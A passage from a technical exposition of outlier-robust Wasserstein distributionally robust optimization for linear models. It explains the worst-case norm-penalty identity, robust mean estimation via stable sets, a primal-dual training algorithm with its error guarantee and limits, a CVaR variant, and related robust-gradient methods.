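where w holds the weights of a linear model. The contaminated sample matters only as evidence about P, and an adversary may have replaced any ε share of it. The radius ρ describes test-time shift alone, so it doesn't have to grow when an outlier moves further away.

Like the DORO formula, this formulation passes both checks that Li and colleagues set for such methods. At ρ = 0 the learner only has to minimise the clean risk using contaminated data, and at ε = 0 the task is ordinary Wasserstein DRO. Passing is easy because the formulation only states a goal. Finding a w that nearly minimises the objective is harder, because the learner doesn't know P and so can't compute the objective.

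### The worst case as a norm penalty

A linear model predicts from w·x, a weighted sum of the input's features x. Li and colleagues consider losses that depend on w only through w·x, are convex in w·x, and have a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that changing w·x by one unit changes the loss by at most L. Absolute error in regression, |w·x − y|, and the hinge loss for labels y = ±1, (1 − y w·x)_+, both meet these conditions with L = 1.

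At test time the adversary may move a point's features but not its label, and the features can take any real values. Let ‖w‖_* be the most that w·x can change when x moves by one unit. This is the dual norm of whichever norm measures the movement. Then

sup { E_Q[ℓ(w, z)] : W₁(P, Q) ≤ ρ } = E_P[ℓ(w, z)] + ρL‖w‖_*.

To show that the left side cannot be larger, we pair the points of P with those of Q so that the features move by ρ on average. Moving x to x′ changes w·x by at most ‖w‖_*‖x′ − x‖, so it changes the loss by at most L times that amount. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

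For the reverse inequality, the slope of a convex function with Lipschitz constant L approaches L in absolute value far out on at least one side. The adversary uses the whole radius ρ by moving a small share δ of the data a distance ρ/δ towards that side, in the direction that changes w·x fastest. As δ shrinks, the slope is close to L in absolute value along nearly all of the path, so the mean loss rises by almost ρL‖w‖_*. With the hinge loss, the adversary moves each class towards the wrong side of the decision boundary.

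Li and colleagues take this result from *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017). *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives two conditions for the formula to be exact at p = 1: the loss is convex, and the data can range over the whole space. If the features are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, the long moves are impossible, so the formula may be only an upper bound.

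The penalty depends on how one measures movement. For w = (3, 4), L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, it is 0.5 under Euclidean distance and 0.7 if only the largest change in any one feature counts, because the dual norm is then |3| + |4| = 7. Learners have long added norm penalties to prevent overfitting, and Blanchet and colleagues include them among the methods that transport-based DRO reproduces.

Squared error has no Lipschitz constant, and its worst case under W₁ is infinite because, as in mean estimation, the adversary can move ever smaller shares of the data ever further. The worst case is finite only at w = 0, so the learner would have to choose the model that ignores all the features. Under W₂ the worst case is finite and equals (√E_P[(w·x − y)²] + ρ‖w‖_*)². *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) proves identities of this kind for several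 losses. But because of the square root, this expression is not a sum with one term per data point, which the algorithm of Li and colleagues needs.

In the W₁ formula, contamination affects only the first term, because the penalty contains no data. The penalty does nothing to remove the contamination, however. Take the earlier regression with eight clean points at x = ±1 and y = x, plus two planted points at (10, −10), and use absolute error with ρ = 0.1. The clean objective is |1 − w| + 0.1|w|, with its minimum at w = 1. On all ten points the objective is

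0.8|1 − w| + 2|1 + w| + 0.1|w|,

with its minimum at w = −1. A larger radius only shrinks the answer, to w = 0 once ρ exceeds 1.2.

### Robust means and stable sets

The gradient of the mean loss is the average of the vectors bᵢxᵢ, where bᵢ is the slope of the loss at point i. In the example, each clean point contributes −1 and each planted point contributes 10 at any w between −1 and 1. The average is 1.2, which pushes w down towards −1. An estimate that ignores the two outlying values gives −1, which pushes w up towards the right answer.

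This also works at w = −0.923, where trimming by loss kept the planted points. The planted points have an absolute error of 0.77 there, compared with 1.92 for the clean points, but their gradients still stand out. If the adversary instead planted both points at (1, −1), their gradients would be 1, which is harder to tell from the clean gradients. They would also do less harm, since the plain average would be −0.6, which still has the right sign.

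The theory of robust mean estimation makes this trade-off precise. A set of points is (ε, δ)-stable if removing any ε share of it moves the mean by at most δ and changes the variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε. Bounded variance is enough for the first property. If the variance in some direction is σ², the mean of any ε share lies at most σ√((1 − ε)/ε) from the overall mean in that direction, so removing that share moves the mean of the rest by at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.01 this is 0.10σ, regardless of the number of dimensions.

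Contaminated points that move the mean a long way also leave a trace in the variance. To move it by cσ√ε, an ε share of the data must lie about cσ/√ε away, which adds about c²σ² to the variance in that direction. The estimator that Li and colleagues describe looks for this trace:

1. Compute the weighted mean and covariance matrix, starting from equal weights.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is greatest, and score each point by its squared distance from the mean along it.
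3. Among the highest-scoring points, which together hold at least an ε share of the weight, reduce each weight in proportion to the score. The highest-scoring point loses all its weight.
4. Repeat until the weights have fallen by more than 2ε in total, and return the last mean computed.

In the regression example with ε = 0.2, the first pass removes both planted points. The method also handles the earlier high-dimensional case, where trimming by loss kept outliers at distance √d along one axis. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, these outliers raise the variance along that axis from 1 to about 100. With enough data, the estimator finds the axis and removes the outliers.

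For clean data with variance at most σ² in every direction, the error is of order σ√ε. The estimator requires ε as an input, but not σ. Newer versions run in time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset.

### The primal-dual algorithm

During training, the vectors bᵢxᵢ are not a fresh sample, because the slopes depend on the current w, which depends on all the earlier steps and hence on the adversary's points. Li and colleagues show that multiplying the points of a stable set by any numbers between −L and L gives another set that is stable enough. The proof is short, because the multiplication raises the mean squared length in any direction by at most a factor of L². The slopes can therefore depend on the data in any way, and the analysis needs no assumption about the labels, which affect the gradient only through the slopes.

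Absolute error and the hinge loss have kinks where the slope jumps, so the algorithm treats the slopes as variables in their own right. Any convex loss satisfies ℓ_y(t) = max over b of { bt − ℓ_y*(b) }, where ℓ_y* is the convex conjugate and b lies between −L and L. For absolute error this is just |t − y| = max { b(t − y) : −1 ≤ b ≤ 1 }. The training problem becomes

min_w max_b { (1/N) Σ (bᵢ xᵢ·w − ℓ*_{yᵢ}(bᵢ)) + ρL‖w‖_* }.

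For fixed slopes, the features affect the choice of w only through the average of the bᵢxᵢ. Each round has four steps:

1. Extrapolate the slopes by adding a multiple of their last change, which keeps them between −3L and 3L.
2. Compute a robust mean of the vectors bᵢxᵢ, with the contamination level set to 2ε.
3. Choose the w that minimises its product with this mean, plus the norm penalty and a quadratic term that keeps w close to its previous value.
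4. Update each slope using the new w and that slope's own data point.

The algorithm outputs a weighted average of the w from all rounds. The quadratic term weakens over the rounds, so the final error depends on the distance from the starting point to the optimum, not on how far the algorithm strays in between.

The algorithm uses the robust estimate only in the second step, and the fourth step uses the contaminated points as they are. This is safe because each slope update uses data from only one point. For absolute error, slope i moves in proportion to w·xᵢ − yᵢ, and the algorithm then clips it to the range from −1 to 1. The planted point at (10, −10) can push its own slope to 1, but it can't change any other slope. In the next round, only the bad points' vectors are still wrong, and the robust mean can handle those.

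### The guarantee and the idea of its proof

Suppose the clean features have variance at most σ² in every direction. With probability 0.99, the learned weights ŵ satisfy

worst-case risk of ŵ ≤ lowest worst-case risk + CσL√ε ‖w_opt‖₂,

where w_opt is the best w with length at most W and C is an unspecified constant. This takes about W²d log(d)/ε training points. The number of rounds is of order 1/√ε and doesn't grow with the dimension.

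The proof compares the real run with an imaginary one on clean data. Clean data may include a few points very far from the mean, so Li and colleagues also treat up to an ε fraction of the clean points as outliers. The remaining clean points form a stable set, and the real sample differs from it in at most a 2ε fraction of points. The imaginary run uses this stable set, but in each round it may replace the true average of the bᵢxᵢ with any vector within distance Δ of that average.

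Both runs start with the same weights and slopes. Suppose that after some round the weights agree and the slopes agree at all the good points. The vectors bᵢxᵢ in the real run are then a 2ε-contaminated version of those in the imaginary run, so the robust mean lies within Δ of the imaginary run's true average, and the imaginary run can use it too. Both runs then choose the same w and make the same slope updates at all the good points, so the agreement carries over to the next round.

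The run on contaminated data is therefore also a valid run on clean data with small errors in the averages. Li and colleagues prove that such a run comes within 3Δ‖w_opt − w₀‖₂ of the minimum on the stable set, where w₀ is the starting point and Δ is of order σL√ε. Going from the stable set back to P adds an error of the same order.

A bound on the variance alone cannot give much more than this. An ε fraction of the clean points may lie σ/√ε from the mean along w, and the learner can't tell whether points that far out are clean or contaminated. The clean risk of w can differ by about σL√ε‖w‖₂ between the two cases.

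### How much the guarantee is worth

Unlike DORO's training algorithm, this one has a proof and tolerates an adversary who deletes clean points. Its radius also doesn't have to cover the distance between the sample and its source, whereas the radius of the outlier-robust Wasserstein ball generally does. However, the algorithm is restricted to linear models with convex Lipschitz losses.

The missing constant makes the bound hard to use. With the hinge loss, w = 0 has a loss of 1 on every point, so the penalty at the optimum cannot exceed 1, and for Euclidean movement ‖w_opt‖₂ is at most 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed error could be as large as 0.2C. If C is 5 or more, the bound allows an error as large as the entire risk of a model that ignores its inputs. Li and colleagues remove the dependence on ‖w_opt‖₂ for the hinge loss by assuming that the clean data are not too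 concentrated, but the error is then of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at ε = 0.01. The bound also requires a large sample. For 1,000 features and ε = 0.01, d log(d)/ε is about 690,000, before multiplying by W² and another unknown constant.

The algorithm takes ε, σ and the distance from w₀ to the optimum as inputs. An upper bound on ε is enough, and doubling ε raises the error bound by about 41%. The learner can start with a generous guess for the distance, halve it repeatedly, and keep the run with the lowest estimated risk. The paper is theoretical, so the method's performance on real data remains unknown.

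For performance on small groups, the choice of ambiguity set matters more than the constants. The objective is a mean loss plus a norm penalty, so it gives a small group no more weight than ERM does. Since labels can't change, every distribution in the ball has the same proportion of each label as P, and a group with different proportions lies outside the ball at any radius. In CelebA, for example, every photograph in the group of blond men is labelled blond, so no ball of this kind contains that group.

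The ball covers some test inputs that bounds on the clean risk do not, such as inputs with a backdoor trigger. If the trigger moves the features by a distance D in a share δ of the test inputs, it shifts the test distribution by a transport distance of at most δD. The guarantee therefore applies to the triggered test data when δD is at most ρ. If an attacker adds the trigger to every input, δ is 1 and the condition becomes D ≤ ρ.

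### Aiming at CVaR instead

The same separation can protect small groups if the learner tries to minimize the CVaR of the loss under the clean distribution. This argument is not in the paper by Li and colleagues, who leave other ambiguity sets to future work. In its dual form, CVaR_α is the minimum over η of E_P[(ℓ − η)_+]/α + η. For the hinge loss and η ≥ 0, the excess (ℓ − η)_+ equals (1 − η − y w·x)_+, which is a hinge loss with a shifted corner. Dividing by α raises its Lipschitz constant from 1 to 1/α.

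For each fixed η, the algorithm can therefore minimise this objective over weights of length at most W, with an error of order σW√ε/α. The learner repeats this for a grid of η values and compares the results using robust estimates of the mean excess, which are available because the hinge loss has bounded variance when the features do.

The error depends on ε and α in the same way as the CVaR-DORO bound with a second moment, but here an efficient algorithm attains it. The guarantee also becomes uninformative just as quickly. When σ = W = 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, σW√ε/α is already 1, which is the CVaR of the model with w = 0. The argument doesn't extend to chi-square DRO, because its dual squares the excess loss, which makes the slopes unbounded.

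### Robust gradients without a test-time shift

Robust gradient estimates were in use before anyone combined them with DRO. Marchis and Loh (2025), in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, trace the approach to work by Diakonikolas and colleagues and by Balakrishnan and colleagues. The learner keeps an ordinary loss, even a non-robust one such as squared error, but estimates each gradient robustly. Prasad and colleagues used one gradient estimator for Huber contamination and another for heavy-tailed data. The second takes the geometric median of block averages, similar to the median of block means described earlier for losses.

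These methods minimise the clean risk, which is the case ρ = 0. Marchis and Loh assume differentiable losses, which is an obstacle to adding the W₁ penalty, even though the penalty does not depend on the data. Absolute error, the hinge loss and the norm penalty all have kinks. Jambulapati and colleagues smoothed the objective in 2021 to avoid this problem, but Li and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee covers only the smoothed objective with an added quadratic term.

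Marchis and Loh also examine whether faster optimisation makes robust estimates more accurate, because each step introduces new estimation error. For heavy-tailed linear regression with a fixed number of features, an accelerated Frank–Wolfe method reduces the error in the weights from order N^(−1/6) to N^(−1/5). For ordinary gradient descent on smooth, strongly convex risks, acceleration reduces the number of steps only by a constant factor.

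Neural networks cause problems for both halves of the method. For a non-convex loss, the mean loss plus ρ times a Lipschitz constant is still an upper bound on the worst case, but *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that the exact worst case is generally hard to compute. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) replaces the Lipschitz constant with a weaker condition that covers more losses, though Li and colleagues caution that the resulting constant is often not explicit. The stability argument for the estimation half fails because a network's gradients are not fixed feature vectors times bounded slopes. Even if the argument held, d would be the number of parameters, so a network with a million parameters would need at least 100 million training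 points at ε = 0.01, up to constants.

*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) goes beyond linear models to any class of classifiers with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility. Its algorithm calls a routine that performs ERM over the class on the order of 1/t⁴ times, where t is a chosen tolerance, and returns a randomised classifier whose clean error rate is at most ε + t. The theorem covers contamination but not test-time shift, though for the error rate one kind of shift is easy to add. If the test distribution lies within TV distance ρ of the clean one and the same rule determines the correct labels, the error rate rises by at most ρ, so the bound becomes ε + t + ρ.
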